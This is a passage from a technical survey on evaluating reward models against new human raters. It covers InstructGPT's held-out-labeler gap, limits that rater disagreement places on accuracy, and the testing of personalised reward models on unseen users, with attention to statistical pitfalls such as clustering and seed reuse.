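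The developers also took both precautions described earlier. They split prompts by customer (by organisation ID, according to the conference appendix) and kept all pairs from one ranking in the same training batch. Each response in a ranking of K responses appears in K − 1 pairs, so shuffling the pairs across batches could update the network on the same response up to K − 1 times in a single pass through the data. Each batch instead contained all the pairs from 64 prompts, up to 2,304 pairs, and updated the network once. The developers averaged the loss over the pairs from each prompt, so a ranking of nine responses (36 pairs) counted as much as a ranking of four (6 pairs).

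Batching affects only training, but splitting by labeler also keeps linked pairs together in the test. Each ranking comes from one person, so all its pairs go to the same side of the split.

### What the 2.8-point gap measures

Both accuracies come from the same models, so the amount of training data cannot explain the gap. Memorisation could explain it if the developers measured the higher accuracy on comparisons used in training. The appendix calls both figures "validation accuracies", which suggests that the developers used new comparisons, but it does not describe the test set for the training labelers. The models also made only one pass over the data, which limits memorisation. The gap therefore probably reflects the change of labelers.

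The prompts could also make the gap understate the effect of new labelers. If the training labelers' test comparisons came from the validation set, their prompts were written by new customers, while the held-out labelers' prompts may have come from customers whose prompts were in the training data. The prompts are also clustered by customer. The validation set had 14,399 customer prompts, an average of 28 per customer, so they came from only about 515 customers.

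The meaning of the ± values is also unclear. According to a caption in the conference version, error bars throughout are 95% confidence intervals, but the developers do not explain how they calculated these two. The values may reflect the number of comparisons, or the spread across groups and seeds, which is not a standard error for new labelers.

With about 40 contractors, a group has about eight people, but it may have fewer because the developers balanced the groups by data and some labelers may have done much more work than others. Suppose the model's underlying accuracy varied between labelers with a standard deviation of 10 points, as in the running example. Even with unlimited judgments from each of 40 labelers, the mean would have a standard error of 1.6 points and a 95% interval of about ±3.1. An interval of ±0.9 would be right only if the standard deviation between labelers were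 just under 3 points.

An analyst could estimate the gap more precisely than either accuracy. Each labeler was in the training group for four models and the held-out group for the fifth, so subtracting each person's accuracy when held out from their accuracy when included would cancel most of the variation between people. This requires accuracies for individual labelers, which the published averages do not provide.

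Taken at face value, the gap means the models' advantage over guessing fell by about an eighth, from 22.4 points to 19.6, so most of what they had learned from one group of contractors carried over to their colleagues.

Those colleagues had a lot in common. OpenAI hired them through Upwork and Scale AI and selected them with a screening test that measured, among other things, how often they agreed with the researchers' rankings. It wrote detailed instructions for them and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Of the 19 who answered a survey, about three quarters were under 35, and 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American.

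Shared instructions can make a model look better at predicting people in general than it is. For example, OpenAI's guide for the final evaluations counted avoiding "overly long or rambling answers" as part of being helpful. A reward model trained on labelers who follow such a rule will learn it and predict held-out labelers who follow it too, but it may be worse at predicting users of the finished product, who have never read the guide. The appendix limits its conclusion to held-out labelers "drawn from the same set as the training labelers", the only kind the experiment tested.

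### A second panel without screening

OpenAI also hired a separate panel from the same vendors. Its members produced no training data and took no screening test. They compared the outputs of the finished language models rather than testing the reward model directly. They preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor GPT-3 about as often as the training labelers did.

This is evidence that InstructGPT had not merely learned the tastes of 40 people, but it is an easier test than predicting individual choices. The training labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and a quality difference that large can outweigh many differences in taste. A reward model also has to choose between responses that are about equally good, where taste matters more.

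*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that labelers in the new panel agreed with each other 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time, compared with 72.6 ± 1.5% for the training labelers, who had been screened. These figures do not show that screening reduces agreement, because the two panels may have judged different responses.

### How disagreement limits accuracy

When raters disagree, no model can predict all of them correctly. Suppose a share q of the population would choose the more popular of two responses. A model that knows nothing about the individual rater does best by always predicting the popular response, and it is then right with probability q. Two randomly chosen raters agree if both choose the popular response or both choose the other, which has probability

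q² + (1 − q)²

An agreement rate of 72.6% is compatible with a ceiling on model accuracy anywhere from 72.6% to 83.6%, depending on how disagreement is distributed. The ceiling is 83.6% if every comparison is equally divisive, with a share q = 0.836 of raters preferring the more popular response. It is 72.6% if raters are unanimous on about 45% of comparisons and evenly split on the rest, because no model can exceed 50% accuracy on an even split.

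If the agreement rate applies to the comparisons in the five-group experiment, and ties are ignored, the 69.6% accuracy for held-out labelers was 3 to 14 points below the ceiling. The 72.4% accuracy for training labelers almost equals their agreement rate, but this does not show that the model had reached its limit.

Much of the disagreement comes from taste rather than carelessness. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found conflicting preferences in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, another public dataset. In the samples of these pairs that they examined by hand, the preferred amount of detail contributed to 38% of the MultiPref conflicts and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones, while factual or other errors contributed to 14% and 24%. A model that adapts to its user could in principle learn such tastes and exceed the ceiling, which applies only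 to models without information about the rater.

Ordinary reward models often do not represent disagreement among annotators at all. Zhang and colleagues found that the models scored the two responses about as far apart on divisive pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed, even after training on every individual label instead of the majority's choice. Accuracy does not show this problem, because any prediction is right half the time on an evenly split pair. Log loss does, because a model that gives one response a probability of 80% has an average log loss of 0.92 on such a pair, compared with 0.69 for a model that predicts 50%.

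### How many raters a model is worth

An accuracy of 70% may be poor if people nearly always agree and excellent if they seldom do. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, therefore compare a model with panels of human raters. The procedure, applied to preferences, is as follows:

1. For each comparison, set aside one rater's choice as the answer to predict.
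2. Score the model's prediction against that choice.
3. Draw a panel of k other raters who judged the same comparison, combine their choices into one prediction, and score it in the same way.
4. Average over comparisons and over the possible choices of raters, then repeat for different values of k.

Resnick and colleagues call the plot of the panel's score against its size a power curve. The model's rater equivalence is the size of the smallest panel that does better than the model, and interpolating between panel sizes on the curve can give a fractional value.

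The calculation below uses the two extreme patterns of disagreement from above, with majority voting in each panel.

| Raters in the panel | Every comparison split 84 to 16 | 45% unanimous, the rest evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (coin flip) | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| 3 | 78.8% | 72.6% |
| 5 | 81.3% | 72.6% |
| unlimited | 83.6% | 72.6% |

In both cases, one rater is more accurate than InstructGPT's reward model was on held-out labelers. By linear interpolation between a coin flip and one rater, the model's 69.6% accuracy is equivalent to about 0.87 of a rater. An accuracy of 75% would be equivalent to between one and three raters in the first case and impossible in the second. The agreement rate alone is therefore not enough to determine how many raters a better model is equivalent to.

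The 0.87 is rough because the accuracy and the agreement rate may come from different comparisons. A panel of k raters requires at least k + 1 labels per comparison, so OpenAI could not have drawn a proper power curve from most of its training data. MultiPref has four labels per comparison, which allows panels of up to three raters.

The results also depend on how the panel combines its judgments, since a poor method makes the humans look worse and the model look better. For example, if a coin flip settles disagreements between two raters, the pair is no more accurate than one rater, even though their disagreement shows that the comparison is divisive. For log loss, Resnick and colleagues give a provably optimal method for turning the panel's choices into a probability for the next rater's choice.

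Resnick and colleagues also argue against the common practice of scoring a model only against the majority's choice. Where there is no objectively right answer, the model's usefulness depends on how often it satisfies a randomly chosen person, which can be measured by scoring it against one rater at a time. If every comparison were split 84 to 16, a model that always predicted the more popular response would score 100% against the majority vote of a very large group, but it would mispredict 16% of individual raters' choices. For questions with a verifiable answer, they recommend using that answer instead of human labels.

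### Expert and crowd raters

The InstructGPT experiment held out labelers from the same workforce. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, compares two workforces. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of MultiPref's 10,461 comparisons. To avoid breaking ties within a pair of raters, Jha focuses on the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts.

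The crowd and expert pools gave different labels on 23.6% of these comparisons, counting "tie" as a label, and preferred opposite responses on 9.2%. A model that reproduced every crowd label would therefore match 76.4% of the expert labels. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot answers, Jha compared labels from the benchmark's authors with labels from recruited experts. Across 246 comparable cases, the labels differed on 30.5%, and the two groups preferred opposite answers on 8.5%.

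Across all MultiPref comparisons, the reversal rate ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the tie-breaking rule for split pools. The 2.5% figure comes from counting every split pool as a tie, which leaves the same reversals, about 265, but divides them by 10,461 instead of 2,885.

These differences need not come from expertise. Two crowdworkers can disagree with two experts simply because individuals disagree, and experts judging the same comparison disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time. Suppose all four raters came from one population and every comparison was split 82 to 18. When both pairs were unanimous, they would still choose opposite responses about 9% of the time, close to the 9.2% Jha observed. Jha does not report whether the result changes when the same four people are regrouped into two mixed pairs, each with one expert and one crowdworker. If mixed pairs chose opposite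 responses as often, the type of rater would explain little of the 9.2%.

Despite the reversals, the six language models in each dataset ranked in the same order under both pools. Jha warns against relying much on this agreement. The changes in the models' win rates between pools had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, so the gap between two models typically changed by about 2.6 points. Two neighbouring models on MultiPref were 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places. When Jha resampled the comparisons, at least one model changed rank in 28% of the resamples.

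Longer leaderboards are more likely to change order because they have more gaps between neighbours and the gaps are smaller. With ten models spread evenly over the same range, neighbours are 2.2 points apart, and each pair has about a 20% chance of swapping. If the swaps are independent, the chance that all nine pairs keep their order is about 0.8⁹, or 13%. Jha estimates an 86% chance of at least one change with ten models and more than 99.9% with twenty. Resampling comparisons keeps the same raters, so it does not fully show what would happen with a new set of experts and crowdworkers.

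Reward models learn from individual labels, so a stable ranking of six systems is weak evidence of how well a reward model trained on crowd labels would predict experts' labels. Jha expects the difference between pools to affect reward-model training but did not test this. A direct test would train one model on MultiPref's crowd labels and another on its expert labels, then score both on labels from held-out people in each pool.

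### What general reward-model benchmarks test

A benchmark usually supplies only test data, so whether its raters are held out depends on who labelled each reward model's training data. Developers can check this only if both datasets identify raters in a compatible way. Benchmark designers have paid more attention to new prompts than to new raters. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compares itself with earlier benchmarks on features such as whether the prompts are unseen, whether humans wrote them and whether each prompt has more than two responses, but not on whether the raters are new. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) likewise defines generalisation in terms of unseen prompts and shifting data. It re-evaluated ten reward models and found large changes from their usual ranking, which shows how much prompts matter but does not address new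 raters.

The human-preference part of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) comes closer to a test on new people. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used 16,038 comparisons by 6,120 visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous language models. Each person cast 2.6 of these votes on average. If everyone voted equally often and the intraclass correlation were 0.05, the design effect would be 1.08, so clustering by rater would hardly widen the error bar. An accuracy of 70% would then have a standard error of about 0.4 points, or slightly more because PPE's accuracy measure excludes ties.

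For a reward model trained on other sources, nearly all these voters are probably new, so its score is good evidence of how well it predicts the preferences of Chatbot Arena visitors. A model trained on earlier Arena votes may have learned from some of the same people. Frick and colleagues point out that they can repeat the collection at any time, which would reduce leakage of test data into training, but they would also have to exclude earlier voters to guarantee new raters.

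Other benchmarks measure correctness rather than agreement with human judgments. Half of PPE uses mathematics, coding and similar tasks where a program can verify the answer, and RewardBench 2 also scores correctness. Rater clustering matters less for such tasks, but a high score does not show that a reward model can predict which of two acceptable answers a new person will prefer.

Some newer benchmarks rely on a few specialists who must reach a consensus. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), which covers long research reports, the preference labels come from AI judges, but three annotators with PhDs also ranked the reports. Their agreement rose from 63% to about 85% after discussion, and the developers discarded unresolved cases. *OSReward* (2026) tests reward models for AI agents that operate computers. Three of six graduate students judged each recorded run, and experienced researchers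 settled any disagreements.

Adjudication makes sense for questions of fact, such as whether an agent completed its task. For matters of taste, it removes the comparisons where new raters are hardest to predict. This can raise a model's accuracy without improving the model, and the score measures agreement with the panel's final verdict rather than with another individual.

Even a precise benchmark score may be a weak guide to how useful a reward model is in practice. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared its benchmark ranking of reward models with their rankings when used to select responses or train a model. The rank correlations were 0.26 for selection and 0.37 for training, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Two alternative benchmarks built from Chatbot Arena and PRISM had lower correlations, between 0.03 and 0.14.

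Publishing individual annotations would solve part of the problem. HelpSteer2 originally came with scores averaged over annotators, and Zhang and colleagues later released the individual annotations for it and for MultiPref. Researchers can calculate agreement from these, but they also need rater identifiers to hold out raters.

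## Personalised reward models tested on new users

A personalised reward model can exceed the limit that disagreement between raters places on an ordinary model's accuracy, because it learns something about a person before predicting their choices. To test it on someone new, researchers must first give it a few of that person's judgments. The score then depends on how many judgments they use and on which people provided enough for both this step and the test.

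### Shared features and personal weights

The design that Barreto and colleagues propose, a reward-feature model, has two parts. A neural network turns each prompt and response into d numbers, the reward features, which are the same for everyone. Each person h also has d weights, and a response's score for that person is the weighted sum of its features:

r_h = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_dφ_d

The Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability, as in an ordinary reward model. Suppose response A is 0.5 higher than response B on the first of two features and 0.2 lower on the second. For a person with weights of 2 and 1, the score difference is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8, which gives a 69% chance of choosing A. For a person with weights of −1 and 2, the difference is −0.5 − 0.4 = −0.9, and the chance falls to 29%.

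During training, the network learns the features and the training raters' weights together, and nobody specifies what the features should measure. For a new person, the developer freezes the network and fits only that person's weights, using logistic regression on the differences in features. This regression has few parameters and can't get stuck in a false optimum. LoRe, the method of Bose and colleagues described earlier, has almost the same structure but requires the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1, which makes it slightly less flexible.

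### Why adaptation and test comparisons must be separate

Ten comparisons are too few to determine 32 weights. Each comparison puts one condition on the weights, and 32 adjustable weights can nearly always satisfy ten conditions. The model could therefore reproduce all ten choices even if the person had chosen by coin flip, so its accuracy on them doesn't show that it has learned the person's preferences.

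Suppose a new rater gives 50 judgments. The developer uses 10 of them to adapt the model, which then correctly predicts 24 of the other 40, an accuracy of 60%. If the model also predicts all 10 adaptation judgments correctly, counting them would raise its accuracy to 34 out of 50, or 68%.

The two sets also shouldn't overlap in substance, so if a person ranked several responses to one prompt, all the resulting pairs belong on the same side of the split. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) order each user's conversations by time. They use the first 50% to learn about the user, the next 20% to choose between versions of the user's personal prompt, and the last 30% for the test. This resembles real use, where a model can learn only from past judgments. They also tune general settings on a separate group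 of validation users, so the test users don't influence those settings.

### Five hundred simulated users

Barreto and colleagues first tested their model on simulated users, whose number and diversity they could control. They measured 13 properties of each response, such as its length, its share of adverbs and how many of its words also appear in the prompt. Each user either likes or dislikes each property and always chooses the response with the higher total. In the standard setting, a user likes each property with probability 0.7, so tastes differ but most users like any given property.

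Sixty such users labelled training data from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts and responses, and 500 others were held out. The adaptation examples came from UltraFeedback's training set and the test comparisons from its test set. The reward model learned 32 features and never had access to the 13 properties.

| Adaptation examples per new user | Accuracy on test comparisons |
|---|---|
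| 1 | 54.8 ± 2.2% |
| 3 | 57.5 ± 1.1% |
| 5 | 58.9 ± 0.6% |
| 10 | 70.5 ± 1.8% |
| 30 | 76.6 ± 7.9% |
| 50 | 77.7 ± 3.3% |
| 90 | 79.0 ± 1.7% |

An ordinary reward model, which ignores individual tastes, was right 62.6% of the time in the same setting. The personalised model beat it by about 8 points with ten examples but did worse with five or fewer. A few choices can fit many combinations of likes and dislikes, and a model that picks the wrong combination predicts worse than it would have from the average opinion.

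The features had to be learned from data with rater identifiers. When Barreto and colleagues took the ordinary model's 1,024 internal features and fitted new weights to the same ten examples, accuracy was 62.9%, practically no improvement. Two language models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, performed at about chance when given the ten choices in their prompts. In a further test, where the simulated user cared only about helpfulness, Gemini's accuracy was 63% without examples and 62% with ten, so it apparently relied on its default criteria for a good answer.

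The ± values are 99% confidence intervals over five runs, each with a newly drawn set of training raters, so they include variation from which raters the model learned from. Studies with a fixed group of real people can't reproduce this variation. The interval for 30 examples is very wide despite the 500 test users, possibly because all the users in a run seem to have labelled the same adaptation examples. If so, an uninformative set would lower accuracy for all of them at once.

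Accuracy on new users also rose as the number of training raters grew from 20 to 100. But the number of judgments per rater stayed roughly constant, so the total training data grew about fivefold. The experiment therefore does not separate the benefit of more raters from that of more data, whereas the bound described earlier compares ways of allocating a fixed number of judgments.

These users are easier to learn than real people. They never contradict themselves, and their choices follow a weighted sum of features, which is the form the model assumes. The 8-point gain shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, but gives little idea of how much the method would help real users.

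### Reward models in the role of users

For a harder test, Barreto and colleagues replaced the simulated users with existing reward models. Eight public reward models labelled UltraFeedback, and ten had already scored the responses in PersonalLLM, another dataset. In each round, one model served as the new user, with 50 adaptation examples, and the rest served as training raters. This is leave-one-rater-out validation with an added adaptation step.

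Reward models tend to agree because each reflects the average preferences in its training data. The researchers therefore kept only examples on which the eight models split 5–3 or 4–4, in both the training and test sets.

This filter makes the task much harder for an ordinary reward model than it may seem. The table shows how often a reward model that perfectly predicts the majority choice of the seven training raters would match the held-out model's choice, averaged over the eight possible held-out models.

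| Split among all eight models | After filtering | Majority of the other seven is right |
|---|---|---|
| 8–0 | removed | 100% |
| 7–1 | removed | 87.5% |
| 6–2 | removed | 75% |
| 5–3 | kept | 62.5% |
| 4–4 | kept | 0% |

The last row is zero because removing one model from an even split always leaves its side in the minority, three against four. If 60% of the remaining examples were split 5–3 and 40% were split 4–4, always predicting the majority choice of the other seven models would be right 37.5% of the time, well below chance. A personalised model could gain an advantage just by learning that the held-out model tends to disagree with the others.

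The reward-feature model matched or significantly beat the ordinary one in most cases. This is evidence that it can learn from disagreement, but the size of its advantage on filtered data is a poor guide to ordinary use, where people often agree. Filtering on the training raters' choices alone would have been cleaner, because the held-out model's labels would then not affect which examples remain in its test.

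Barreto and colleagues expect a larger advantage with the people whose preferences these reward models average, since averaging smooths out many individual differences. But individual people are less consistent than a reward model, which would reduce the advantage.

### Results on real people

The poor results with one to five examples suggest that a new user's weights need a good starting point. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, train a model to have one. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, scores responses with a weighted combination of two shared scoring functions. Training repeats three steps:

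1. Take a training user and adjust the starting weights slightly, using 10% of that user's training comparisons.
2. Measure how well the adjusted model predicts the other 90%.
3. Change the starting weights and the shared functions so that predictions after such an adjustment improve.

The third step gives more weight to users whose choices the model predicts badly. Because adaptation is part of training, the starting weights already contain what most users share.

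Cai and colleagues tested the method on 1,287 users of PRISM, who rated responses in their own conversations, and on the 40 Reddit TLDR workers mentioned earlier. They randomly split the people into seen and unseen halves, and repeated the experiment with 20 such splits. On PRISM, the method correctly predicted 65.3% of seen users' choices and 65.2% of unseen users' choices, compared with 64.3% and 64.2% for an ordinary reward model. For both groups on Reddit TLDR, the method correctly predicted 69.6% of choices and the ordinary model 67.8%.

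Personalisation therefore added one point on PRISM and nearly two on Reddit TLDR, much less than in the simulation. Even the ordinary model did no worse on new people, unlike InstructGPT's reward model, which lost 2.8 points on held-out labelers. A likely explanation is that the ordinary model here used fixed features from an existing reward model, so little was left to train and it was less able to fit its raters' habits.

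Ryan and colleagues built a benchmark, PersonalRewardBench, from 131 Chatbot Arena users and 723 PRISM users, reserving 89 and 378 of them, respectively, for testing. Their method, SynthesizeMe, prompts a language model to guess why a user made past choices, keeps the guesses that help predict that user's other choices, and turns them into a short written persona. It then adds the persona and a few of the user's past choices to the prompt of a language model that judges new responses. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, accuracy rose from 56.7% to 62.0% on Chatbot Arena and from 54.4% to 57.0% on PRISM.

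A reward model trained on the two datasets did better even without personalisation, at 71.5% on Chatbot Arena and 63.5% on PRISM. But this comparison mixes two tasks, because the model's training data included the test users' earlier judgments and left out only their final comparisons. Adding personas raised its accuracy on Chatbot Arena to 72.2%.

All the Chatbot Arena accuracies for trained reward models are multiples of 1/284, which suggests a test set of 284 comparisons, about three per user. If so, the last increase, from 71.5% to 72.2%, is only two more correct predictions, 205 instead of 203.

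The error bars are 95% bootstrap intervals. For trained reward models, they are about as wide as resampling 284 single comparisons would produce. Resampling people instead would probably change little, since each person made only three comparisons. The intervals for prompted judges are narrower, at about ±4 points, which is the width expected from 568 independent results. This is probably because each judge saw every pair in both orders and the bootstrap treated the two verdicts as separate. If the two verdicts usually agree, the interval for SynthesizeMe should be closer to ±5.6 points.

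Clustering matters more on PRISM. The intervals are as wide as would be expected if about 3,000 comparisons, or eight per test user, were independent. But many of these comparisons come from the same turn of a conversation, because Ryan and colleagues made every possible pair from each set of rated responses and dropped only pairs with similar ratings. The true uncertainty is therefore probably greater than the reported 1.2 to 1.8 points.

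| Method and data | Held-out users | Adaptation data per user | Seen | Unseen | Source of the error bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward features, simulated users | 500 | 10 comparisons | – | 70.5 ± 1.8% | 99% interval over 5 runs |
| SynthesizeMe, Chatbot Arena | 89 | first 70% of conversations | – | 62.0 ± 4.0% | 95% bootstrap interval |
| SynthesizeMe, PRISM | 378 | first 70% of conversations | – | 57.0 ± 1.3% | 95% bootstrap interval |
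| Meta Reward Modeling, PRISM | about 643 | about 3 conversations | 65.3 ± 0.6% | 65.2 ± 0.5% | standard deviation over 20 splits |
| Meta Reward Modeling, Reddit TLDR | 20 | 50 comparisons | 69.6 ± 0.9% | 69.6 ± 0.8% | standard deviation over 20 splits |

The rows are not a ranking of the methods. Ryan and colleagues, for example, removed pairs on which five language models agreed, because they seemed too obvious or perhaps mislabelled. As with the filter for reward models, this lowers accuracy by removing the easy cases. Llama 3.3 70B was also one of the five filtering models, so its own verdicts helped decide which pairs it was later tested on as a judge.

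A reward model can also serve new users by drawing on the preferences of similar users. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to describe a user's preferences, write scoring criteria to match and score each response against them. It also groups users with similar preferences, assigns each new user to the nearest group and finds the most similar users in that group. The final score adds the average of several scores for the new user to the average of the scores these neighbours would probably give. The paper reports an average improvement of 2.31% over earlier methods on personalised benchmarks, and about 3% more from sampling several scores and including the neighbours' scores.

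Borrowing data from other users creates another way for test data to leak. The groups and the neighbours' histories are part of the shared model, so a valid test on new users has to build them without the test users' data. Otherwise, a test user's judgments may already have shaped the group that user joins.

### When every seed reuses the same people

*PerSPL* supplements each user's few judgments with responses that nobody has rated. It predicts which of these the user would like and trains on the predictions. This requires scores that are comparable across prompts, which the Bradley-Terry model does not provide. For example, a model can score the preferred and rejected responses 101 and 100 for one prompt and 1 and 0 for another. It then predicts both choices correctly, but the rejected response to the first prompt scores far above the preferred response to the second. PerSPL therefore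 adds a penalty that pulls the average score of each pair towards zero. It then estimates, for each user, the probability that a response with a given score is one the user would choose, and keeps only the confident predictions.

In its Chatbot Arena test, *PerSPL* used 25 labelled pairs from each seen user and 12 from each unseen user. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five random seeds. Skywork V2 is an existing reward model, used unchanged.

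| Model | Seen users | Unseen users |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, frozen | 80.3 ± 1.4% | 76.9 ± 1.4% |
| Ordinary reward model | 80.3 ± 2.0% | 78.1 ± 3.0% |
| LoRe | 81.3 ± 2.1% | 78.4 ± 2.1% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 80.7 ± 1.4% | 77.2 ± 1.6% |
| PerSPL | 83.0 ± 3.0% | 81.0 ± 2.4% |

The frozen model is a control because it learned from neither group. It still did 3.4 points worse on unseen users, so their comparisons must have been harder to predict. PerSPL's gap of 2 points therefore doesn't show that it works less well for new people. Compared with the frozen model, PerSPL gained 2.7 points on seen users and 4.1 on unseen users.

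The standard deviations are harder to interpret. Suppose a researcher tests a frozen model on the 20 raters of the running example, and each seed makes a different random 10 of them the unseen group. Each rater's accuracy stays the same, so if an easy rater moves into the unseen group, the unseen average rises and the seen average falls by the same amount. The average over all 20 is identical for every seed, so its standard deviation across seeds is zero, even though its standard error as an estimate for other people is still 2.7 points.

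The unseen group's accuracy does vary from seed to seed. If S² is the variance of the m raters' observed accuracies, the average of a random half has the variance

S² / (m/2) × (1 − 1/2) = S² / m

where the factor 1 − 1/2 accounts for drawing half of a fixed group without replacement. In the example, the standard deviation is 2.7 points. For a frozen model, the spread of the unseen average over random halves thus happens to match the standard error of the average over all 20 raters. But it would be wrong to divide it by the square root of the number of seeds. With 1,000 seeds, that would give less than 0.1 points, although nobody had recruited a single new rater.

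The Chatbot Arena results fit this pattern. Skywork V2 has the same standard deviation for seen and unseen users, as any frozen model would if each seed split the same people into equal halves. Every seed also has 571 test comparisons. If every seed uses the same people and comparisons, and the overall score weights everyone equally, the standard deviation of Skywork V2's overall accuracy is zero, which doesn't measure how well the model would predict other people's preferences.

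Meta Reward Modeling's results on Reddit TLDR show a similar effect. Over the 20 splits, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.9 points for seen workers and 0.8 for unseen workers, but only 0.3 overall. If the two halves had varied independently, the overall standard deviation would have been 0.6. It was lower mostly because gains in one half cancelled losses in the other.

*PerSPL* also reports 95% intervals for its advantage over the strongest baseline, pairing the two methods by seed. The intervals exclude zero in all comparisons for seen users and overall accuracy, and in four of the five for unseen users. The bootstrap used to compute them resamples the five seed-level differences 20,000 times, but it does not resample users.

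Five differences are very few for a bootstrap. If PerSPL wins with all five seeds, every resampled average is positive, so the interval has to exclude zero. Even with independent seeds, one of two equally good methods would win all five about 6% of the time, and seeds that reuse the same people aren't independent.

To calculate an interval for new people, the researcher would instead average each user's difference between the two methods over the seeds in which that user was unseen, then apply the cluster bootstrap to these averages. This keeps the advantage of pairing but does not include the effect of training on different people. Including that effect would also require refitting the models on resampled training users.

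Laboratories' results for the same baseline can also differ by more than the reported gains. On Reddit TLDR with 100 comparisons per seen worker, *PerSPL* reports 64.3% accuracy on unseen workers for the ordinary reward model, while Cai and colleagues report 67.8%. PerSPL's advantage over Meta Reward Modeling in the same test is 0.3 points.

### Who gets into the test, and who is served worse

Testing adaptation requires users who have given enough judgments to both adapt the model and test it, which excludes most users on Chatbot Arena. Ryan and colleagues started with 33,000 comparisons from 13,383 users, about 2.5 each. Only 1,004 users, or 7.5%, had at least five. After further filters for suitable questions and disputed answers, 131 remained, about 1% of the original users. The Chatbot Arena test in *PerSPL* is more selective, since a seen user needs 25 comparisons for training and others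 for testing.

The threshold matters less in the other datasets. Cai and colleagues dropped PRISM users with fewer than six conversations but kept 1,287 people, about 92% of the 1,396 users Ryan and colleagues had before their own filtering. On Reddit TLDR, they required at least 50 judgments, but the 40 workers who remained averaged about 3,750 labelled pairs each. These workers are probably far more practised than ordinary users, whatever the threshold.

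Some selection of users is appropriate because a product can only adapt to people who provide examples. A test on active users estimates the benefit for active users, but not for someone who gives two judgments and leaves. The results with one to five examples are more relevant to that person, and in the simulation those were worse than no personalisation.

Personalisation can also lower accuracy for some users while raising the average. If it raised accuracy by 6 points for 60% of users and lowered it by 4.5 points for the other 40%, the average gain would be 1.8 points, the same as Meta Reward Modeling's gain on Reddit TLDR.

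In Cai and colleagues' PRISM analysis, their model's accuracy on unseen users averaged 64.9%, but was only 37.9% for the tenth of users it predicted worst. Without the extra weight for difficult users during training, accuracy for the worst tenth was 37.2%, so the weighting made little difference.

Chance could produce much of a below-50% result for the worst tenth of users, even though such a result suggests that the model gets their tastes backwards. This group contains the users with the lowest observed accuracies, including some whose accuracy is low by chance. If the model were 65% accurate for every user, and each user had ten independent test comparisons, the worst tenth would still average about 37%. With 25 comparisons each, it would average about 48%. Pairs from the same conversation are not independent, so the effective number of comparisons can be much smaller than the number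 of rows.

A researcher can remove this effect by dividing each user's test comparisons into two halves, keeping whole conversations together. The researcher uses the first half to find the tenth of users for whom the model is least accurate, then measures its accuracy for them on the second half. If that accuracy is about 65%, their low first-half results were mostly bad luck. If it is still far below the average, the model serves them worse. Applying the same procedure to the difference in accuracy between the personalised and ordinary models would show whether personalisation harms some users.

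## How much human raters' judgments depend on the rater

The intraclass correlation of 0.05 in the running example is invented, and real estimates for human preference judgments are scarce. The few relevant studies measure correlation within different groups: votes on the same prompt, choices by the same reader, or safety ratings by the same person. These groupings are not interchangeable, so a low correlation within prompts does not rule out a high one within raters.

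### Arena votes clustered by prompt

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) estimates how many votes it takes to tell two language models apart. If people prefer one model with probability 0.5 + δ, a test needs about 2.63/δ² independent votes for a 90% chance of detecting the preference. For a model that wins 55% of the time, that is about 1,050 votes.

The formula assumes that votes are independent. Lee checked this on Chatbot Arena by comparing naive standard errors with standard errors clustered by prompt. For pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, the median ratio between the two was 1.000 and the 99th percentile was below 1.001.

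For a given pair of models, more than 99.9% of prompts had only one vote. With one vote per cluster, the design effect is 1 for every value of ρ, so the result could hardly have been different. The ratio reflects how rarely prompts recur and does not measure whether people who judge the same prompt tend to agree.

It also provides no information about raters, because Lee did not cluster the votes by voter. The effect of rater clustering is probably small on Chatbot Arena too, but only because each visitor casts few votes, 2.6 on average in the PPE data. Contractors who give hundreds of judgments each could have the same ρ and a far larger design effect.

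Having one vote per prompt also limits Lee's estimates of the variance between and within prompts. For Chatbot Arena, Lee finds a variance of 0.102 between prompts and 0.000 within them, compared with 0.066 and 0.015 for MT-Bench, which has several judgments per question. With a single vote, a prompt's win rate can only be 0 or 1, so the calculation assigns all the variance to prompts. The 0.102 therefore includes chance and differences between voters, as well as differences between prompts.

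In a separate sensitivity analysis, Lee goes to the opposite extreme and treats all votes as one cluster. The effective sample size then cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between votes in the same cluster. Even with ρ at only 0.001, the limit is 1,000, so no number of votes could match 1,050 independent ones.

### Seven readers and 60 pairs of stories

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) comes closer to measuring how much preferences depend on the rater. Seven readers compared 60 pairs of short stories by language models, with 20 pairs in each of three match-ups. Each pair had one story from a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem before answering, and one from a model without that training. The readers chose the better story in each pair on five qualities, such as empathy and engagement, and then overall, which gives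 18 results based on 140 choices each.

All seven readers judged every pair, so the researchers fitted a regression with crossed random effects to each result:

log odds that reader a prefers the reasoning model's story in pair i = β + uᵢ + vₐ

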